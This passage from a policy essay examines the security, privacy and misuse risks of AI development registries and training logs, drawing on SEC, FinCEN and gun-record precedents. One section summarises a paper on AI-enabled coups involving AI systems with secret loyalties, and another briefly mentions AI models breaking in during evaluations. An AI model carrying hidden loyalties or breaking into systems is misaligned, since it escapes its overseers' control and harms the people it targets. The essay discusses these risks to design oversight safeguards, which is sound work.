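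A central archive may need to be much more secure than the companies' own archives to justify centralising the records, because stealing all five companies' records at once could do more harm than five separate thefts. The thief could combine the records, and all five companies would have to respond in the same week. If each company's archive had a 4% yearly risk of theft, and a combined theft did three times as much harm as five separate ones, centralising would reduce expected harm only if the central archive's yearly risk were below about 1.3%.

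The one-in-ten-million figure depends heavily on assuming that breaches at the five companies are independent. In the last row, all five use the same supplier, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in its product exposes all of them. Each company still has a total risk of 4%, but the chance that all five are exposed is nearly 100,000 times higher than in the first row.

The three government breaches show how such links arise. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reports that the intruder at CISA exploited flaws in equipment from Ivanti, which has many other customers. Security Affairs reported that the attackers at OPM used a contractor's username and password. A contractor may work for several AI developers. The EDGAR hacker had earlier broken into newswire services to steal unpublished announcements, so an attacker who profits from one kind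 of record may look for it elsewhere.

In practice, companies also face different levels of risk. If four of the companies have a 2% risk and the fifth has 12%, the average is still 4%, but the fifth accounts for 60% of the expected losses. It would gain the most from moving its records to a well-defended central store, while the other four might be better off keeping theirs.

A central office can afford a full-time security team that a small developer can't, but it also gives attackers a reason to try harder. The securities industry group SIFMA (2025) called a central database of stock trades a "ripe target" for criminals. The three breaches show that a government office can't assume its risk is close to zero, but they don't show which effect is stronger, because all three happened to central databases and there are no scattered ones to compare them with.

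### Altered and lost records

Someone who can write to an archive may do more damage than someone who can only read it. The intruder at CISA installed a program that could run commands and write files on the device, though CISA found no sign that the intruder had reached the plants' data.

At an AI registry, an intruder with this power could mark Tern as unregistered. If the law barred businesses from using unregistered models, 5,000 customers might stop using it before anyone noticed the false entry. The intruder could also change the parent hash of a model with a known security flaw, so that an investigator tracing the flaw would miss that model. The office could detect such changes by comparing its entries with the companies' copies and with the hashes that outside witnesses hold. After a serious breach, it would have to compare every entry, and nobody could safely rely on any of them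 until it had finished.

Records can also be lost, for instance if an attacker encrypts them and demands a ransom, or if technicians make a mistake while moving them to a new system. Keeping more copies makes loss less likely but theft more likely. If each copy has a 2% yearly chance of destruction, Alder would have a 0.04% chance of losing both of two independent copies in a year. But if each copy also has a 4% yearly chance of theft, keeping a second copy raises the chance of at least one being stolen from 4% to nearly 8%.

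Encrypting the backup helps, since a thief can't read it without the key. But if Alder loses the key, it can't read the backup either.

### What each protection costs an investigator

Stock market regulators have spent years arguing about how much data to collect. They used to gather trading records from scattered systems, which made it impractical to follow an order as brokers split it up and sent it to different markets. The consolidated audit trail, the database SIFMA criticised, put them in one place. At a 2017 hearing, Senator Mike Crapo wanted regulators to collect personal data only when "absolutely necessary", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-134*. According to SC Media, Clayton replied that this was the wrong time to limit the SEC's access to sensitive information, because the database would help it find insider trading it would otherwise miss.

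The SEC later moved towards Crapo's position. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) removed customers' names, addresses and birth years from the database and required the deletion of those already there. Each customer still has an anonymous identifier, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the person's name.

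An AI registry could do the same by giving each person with access to Tern's weights a number and leaving the names with Alder, so a thief would get only a list of numbers. However, when regulators ask a broker about a customer, the broker is usually not the suspect, whereas an investigator asking about Alder's staff would often be investigating Alder. By asking, she would alert the company to which employee she was interested in.

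Collecting less can also make it harder to help the victims of a breach. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people whom plants had submitted for terrorism checks, so it could not warn them directly. It had to ask the plants to notify these people or voluntarily provide their contact details.

Clayton's agency also considered collecting market-sensitive information later, when it would be worth less to a thief. Alder could likewise report the details of a training run after releasing the model. But an inspector could not then compare the declaration with chip and power readings during the run.

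If a registry stores only hashes, a thief who breaches it would not get the documents. Its operators could still search for every model with a particular parent hash and so trace a flaw from one company to another. But an investigator could read a test report only if Alder had kept it and handed it over.

Hashes also protect information poorly when it has few possible values. A commenter quoted by the SEC pointed out that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so an attacker could hash all of them and look for matches in the trading database. At 10 million hashes a second, this would take 100 seconds. A thief could find the size of Alder's cluster in the same way, by hashing every plausible number of chips. Hashes of model weights don't have this weakness, because nobody could try every possible file.

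Random numbers like those in Alder's log entries would prevent these guesses. But the same person would then have a different hash in every entry, so an investigator could no longer search for all the entries about her. The stock exchanges therefore keep repeatable values and protect them in an isolated database that only a few staff can enter, temporarily, to fix operational problems.

Separate databases make it harder to steal everything at once. OPM found no evidence that the thieves reached its separate payroll, health and retirement systems. But they took both personnel data and background checks, so separation offers limited protection if an attacker can move between systems. A registry could keep run dates, cluster sizes and energy reports in three databases with different administrators and passwords. An investigator would then need three permissions to repeat the calculation about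 Tern, and might have to match records that list the same cluster under different names.

Offline storage suits the most dangerous records, such as transcripts of successful cyberattacks. The registry could keep them on encrypted disks in a vault, disconnected from any network. A remote hacker couldn't reach them, and an attacker who encrypted the main archive couldn't damage them. But investigators couldn't search them remotely, and if fetching a disk took two days, the records would arrive too late for a warning due within 24 hours. The disks also lose this protection whenever someone connects them to a networked computer.

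Early deletion limits how many years of records a single breach can expose. The chemical plants' legal duty to file had expired in July 2023, as TechTarget noted, but CISA still had staff submissions going back to December 2015 when an intruder broke in six months later. If CISA had deleted them when the duty ended, the breach could not have put them at risk. But the plants might then have had to submit everything again if Congress had revived the programme.

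Deleting AI records early would mainly hurt investigators who discover a problem late. If Anthropic had deleted its evaluation transcripts after 90 days, the evidence of its models' first break-in, in April 2026, might have been gone before the company announced it. A registry could delete routine records early and keep those from incidents and dangerous-capability tests longer, but those are the records a thief would most want.

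## How the holders of the records could misuse them

The people who run an archive can misuse its records without breaking in. Officials could use Alder's records to punish or pressure the company, and Alder's executives could use them against their own staff. Encryption offers little protection against this kind of misuse, because the holder has the keys and often a legal right to use them.

### How officials could misuse a registry

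An official who wants to punish a company need not invent a violation, because every developer sometimes files late or gets a figure wrong. If Alder's chief executive criticises the governor, the office could pursue Alder's mistakes and ignore identical ones by its competitors. Published enforcement figures would make such selective enforcement easier to notice. Suppose five companies make 40 late filings in two years, 8 of them Alder's, and the office investigates three, all Alder's. If it had picked three late filings at random, the probability of this would be

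(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.6%.

This is a reason to ask questions but not proof, since Alder's filings may have been later or more misleading than the others. With only one investigation, the probability would be 20%, so a single case is almost no evidence. The law can also limit which mistakes an official may punish. ARI would protect developers who correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would not allow a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, though the office could still punish the disclosed conduct.

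Officials can leak secrets to a competitor without copying a file. An examiner who reads that Alder's next run will be three times the size of Tern's could take a job at a rival and bring that knowledge along. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine. But few people have the necessary expertise, and a long ban on working in the industry would discourage them from joining the office.

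Function creep is the gradual expansion of the uses of records beyond their original purpose. For example, the immigration service might ask the registry who has access to Tern's weights to check their visas, and the tax office might then ask for the same list. Each request could seem reasonable on its own. A law could list the permitted uses and forbid the registry from sharing records with other agencies, but a court may still order the registry to disclose them.

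A court can order a company to keep records and give them to its opponents in a lawsuit, as happened in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, because they might contain evidence about copied articles. The order covered ordinary users who had nothing to do with the dispute, but not business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI had to keep new conversations until September 2025. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026. Conversations that people had written to get help from a chatbot became evidence in somebody else's lawsuit, though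 the court restricted who could see them and nobody misused them. If Alder promised its engineers that it would delete their transcripts after 90 days, a judge could likewise order it to keep them longer.

Training logs also show who worked on which problem, with whom and at what hours. An intelligence agency with the logs of five companies could identify most of the field's leading researchers and question those who planned to move abroad. Replacing names with numbers would offer little protection if an engineer kept the same number for years, because a single clue, such as a conference talk about a run whose launch time is in the log, could link her to all those years of records. Alder could therefore give each person a new number for every project, though an auditor would then need Alder's help to follow someone from one project to the next.

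The government already takes part in some release decisions, so officials could use a filing to pressure a developer into changing what its model says. They might keep asking for more details about Tern until Alder changed how the model answers questions about the president. Hyperdimensional points out that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A delay of a few weeks is therefore expensive, and Alder might give in because a lawsuit would take longer. It would help to set a deadline for accepting complete filings and to require both sides to record every request. Under ARI's plan, a court would also need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold an emergency order. These limits would do little to stop an official from threatening a developer by telephone.

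Even if Alder trusts the present office, the records may outlast the government that collected them. A later government could repeal the confidentiality rules and search the old files for companies that had refused to work with its army. One legislature can't stop the next from changing the law, so the only lasting protection against this is for the office to delete sensitive records or never collect them. A foreign state could also order a university on its territory to hand over the copy it holds as a witness. Alder can limit this danger more easily, by giving foreign witnesses only hashes and keeping the key shares for its archive in several countries.

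### Misuse inside the company

Alder's executives could also hide their own training runs. The chief executive might tell an engineer to label a run "hardware test" and an administrator to leave it out of the audit trail. Alder could make this harder by having the scheduler refuse jobs without a log entry, and by sending monthly totals of chip use to the board and an outside witness. A secret run on 5,000 of Alder's 80,000 chips for a month would leave about 6% of that month's chip-hours unexplained. The board should ask about a gap of this size, but executives could attribute a smaller one to repairs.

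Managers could also use the logs to watch staff who disagree with them. A manager might search a critic's log entries for short working days and use them as grounds to dismiss her. If a board committee has to approve the search, it may trust the manager's explanation. Alder could also forbid the use of logs in performance reviews and notify each employee 60 days after a search of their entries, unless a director from outside management agrees to a longer delay. The critic could then challenge a search that had no proper reason.

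### The case against a registry

Opponents argue that a registry would do harm even if every official were honest, because they expect it to grow into a licensing system whatever its original design. McKernon and colleagues want to keep registration and licensing separate, but the later uses they list include restricting who may use the most powerful models and writing new laws that depend on whether a model is open source. Once a database exists, each of these steps needs only an amendment. Careful design can't refute a prediction about what legislators will do, but it isn't inevitable that they will take the next step.

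A registry could also favour large companies. If compliance costs $1 million a year, Alder spends 0.05% of its $2 billion revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 10%. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that future rules may reach start-ups and warn against overburdening them. They add that excessive reporting could slow development or deter companies from complying. The three state laws leave most duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which answers much of this objection for now. Large companies would still influence the rules, because officials looking for workable standards would probably start with the practices of firms that already have compliance departments.

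An open-source developer who publishes a model's weights can't see who downloads them, list every derivative or monitor how people use the model. A form designed for companies like Alder would require information she can't get. She might also be held responsible for what strangers do with her model, and could decide not to publish it. A fairer form would cover only the model as she released it. Supporters of registration reply that open models need closer tracking because nobody can withdraw them.

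The constitutional objections in the United States concern searches and speech. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An AI law that let officials inspect Alder's logs at any time could fail for the same reason. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated controversial content. Alder could argue that its opinion of Tern's catastrophic risks is also protected speech. The argument would be weaker against a duty to report a plain fact, such as the number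 of chips in a cluster.

Opponents also worry about who would control the technology. Hyperdimensional argues that if governments allow only a few organisations to use frontier models, the winners will be groups that already have great economic and political power, including the federal government, and that this is inconsistent with a democratic republic. A registry need not restrict access, but a complete list of models would make it easier for officials to restrict them.

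### The case that missing records concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also warns about narrow access but calls for more logging. It argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do this work, a few people might seize power without them. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with built-in secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. It recommends that developers log and monitor internal use, check models for secret loyalties, and share information about capabilities with people outside the leading project.

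Suppose Alder's chief executive wants a copy of Tern that obeys only him. Without proper records, he might need only one engineer's help. With the controls described above, he would also need the help of the log's administrator and the person who reports chip use to the board. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, his chance of getting all the help he needed would be 12.5% instead of 50%. He would try to choose loyal people, so the real difference could be smaller, but each extra person he had to ask could also report him.

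The coup argument is a forecast about systems more capable than today's and isn't based on any actual coup. It also depends on who reads the log. If the chief executive controls the security team, the log would mostly help him identify opponents. The small group that seizes power could also be a government, and a registry would then show it what every rival could do. The argument therefore supports giving records to several readers who don't answer to the same leader, such as a board, a court and a legislative committee. It also supports logging the government's own use of frontier models, which a registry of developers would not cover.

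### Three American precedents

The dispute over stock-trading records shows that a central database can remain useful without its most sensitive contents. The SEC required the database, called the consolidated audit trail, after the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. It received 154 trillion trading events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The original plan included customers' personal details, and an industry association objected that collecting them violated the Fourth Amendment.

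The SEC gave way in stages, dropping the requirement for Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020 and the one for Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent by order and extended them to foreign customers. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited data from the audit trail in prosecuting an alleged $47 million trading fraud. The Project 2025 manifesto, to which SEC chairman Paul Atkins contributed, had called for abolishing the system.

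On 20 November 2026 the SEC instead proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations that now own it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) had already warned that a transfer would probably not be complete until late 2027. Critics of government surveillance have won the removal of personal data, but the government may soon hold the remaining data directly. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) had raised the possibility of more limited surveillance in a February letter to Atkins.

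The US register of company owners shows how quickly a government can reverse a policy. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto in January 2021 to expose criminals who hide behind anonymous companies. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that the rules initially required tens of millions of companies to identify the people who ultimately own or control them. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also announced that it would delete what Americans had already filed. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still name their foreign owners.

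The Treasury argued that reports from domestic companies would not be highly useful in fighting crime, and that banks already ask their customers about ownership. Some senators and law enforcement groups disagreed, according to Mondaq's *The Final Nail In The Corporate Transparency Act Coffin* (2026). Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that a foreign owner may now avoid reporting by forming an American company. The act remains in force, so National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) predicts further lawsuits. A later administration could also restore the reporting requirement.

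The deletion protects people who feared a database of small business owners, but the Treasury emptied most of the register without Congress repealing the law behind it. An office that held AI filings could likewise exempt a favoured company and delete its file. Outside witnesses with hashes of the filings could prove that the file had existed, and a court might still be able to get the company's own copy.

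Congress has gone furthest in preventing a central database of gun owners. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 bars federal officials from making rules that would move dealers' sales records to a government facility or set up a registration system for guns, owners or sales. Dealers keep the records, so to trace a gun found at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought it, then follows the sales to the shop and the gun's first retail buyer. Someone investigating an AI model could trace it through its parent hashes in the same way, with each company keeping its own records.

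The ban has exceptions. Dealers who close their businesses must send their records to ATF, which stores them as images that its staff can't search by a buyer's name. Under a 1934 law, the government also keeps a central register of machine guns and a few other weapons. A narrow register of the most dangerous items can therefore exist alongside a ban on a general one, though many gun owners accept neither arrangement. Funding laws separately forbid ATF to centralise dealers' records. In *Firearms Data* (2016), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that two of four ATF data systems had not always complied with this restriction.

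### How well the safeguards work

Limits on what records may be used for are hard to enforce. According to *Letting the CAT in*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the SEC's proposed rule would let only authorised regulatory staff use the audit trail, and only for regulatory purposes. "Regulatory purposes" could cover almost any investigation of a company the SEC oversees. The gun law instead forbids the government to build a particular database, and outsiders can check whether a database exists more easily than they can check an official's motives. An AI law could similarly forbid the registry to hold staff names or to link its files with immigration records. Because auditors may take years to discover a violation, the law should also let Alder sue over one and keep improperly obtained records out of court.

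Judicial approval would stop an official from browsing Alder's records out of curiosity or spite, because he would have to tell a judge what he wanted and why. It would do less to stop the records from being used for new purposes. The judges who issued the ChatGPT orders asked mainly whether the conversations were relevant to the case. A judge may also hear only the government's side, particularly if the registry holds the records and Alder doesn't know about the request. The law should therefore require notice to Alder before disclosure, or soon afterwards if advance notice would let somebody destroy evidence.

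Independent custody means that neither the developer nor the agency investigating it holds the records. The securities industry's experience with a separate operator was poor. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the existing arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the one for 2026 was still about $156 million. The exchanges that own the system also use it and pay for it, so this is weak evidence about a neutral custodian. But any custodian needs funding, and one whose budget a ministry can cut every year may find it hard to refuse that ministry's requests.

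Leaving the records with developers avoids having to fund a custodian but slows investigators down. Under the SEC's older system for requesting trading records, firms have ten business days to answer. That delay would be acceptable in an audit of Tern's release, but not if Tern were attacking another company.

Published access statistics would let outsiders notice unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in requests about one developer. The figures must count records as well as requests, because an official could copy 10,000 files in one request and then search the copy without leaving a trace in the registry. Because there are so few developers, detailed figures could also reveal a secret investigation, so the custodian might have to delay publishing them by a year. A legislative committee could see them immediately.

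Expiry dates limit how much data a later government can inherit. Alder's registry could delete staff names after two years but keep hashes and approvals for ten, since an investigator is more likely to need the approvals and a hostile government would be more interested in the names. Even if deletion stops when an investigation begins, executives who know the deletion date can try to delay the investigation until the evidence is gone. ARI would end its regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but a law's lapse does not automatically delete the records collected under it. FinCEN announced the deletion of Americans' ownership records more than sixteen months after it stopped requiring them.
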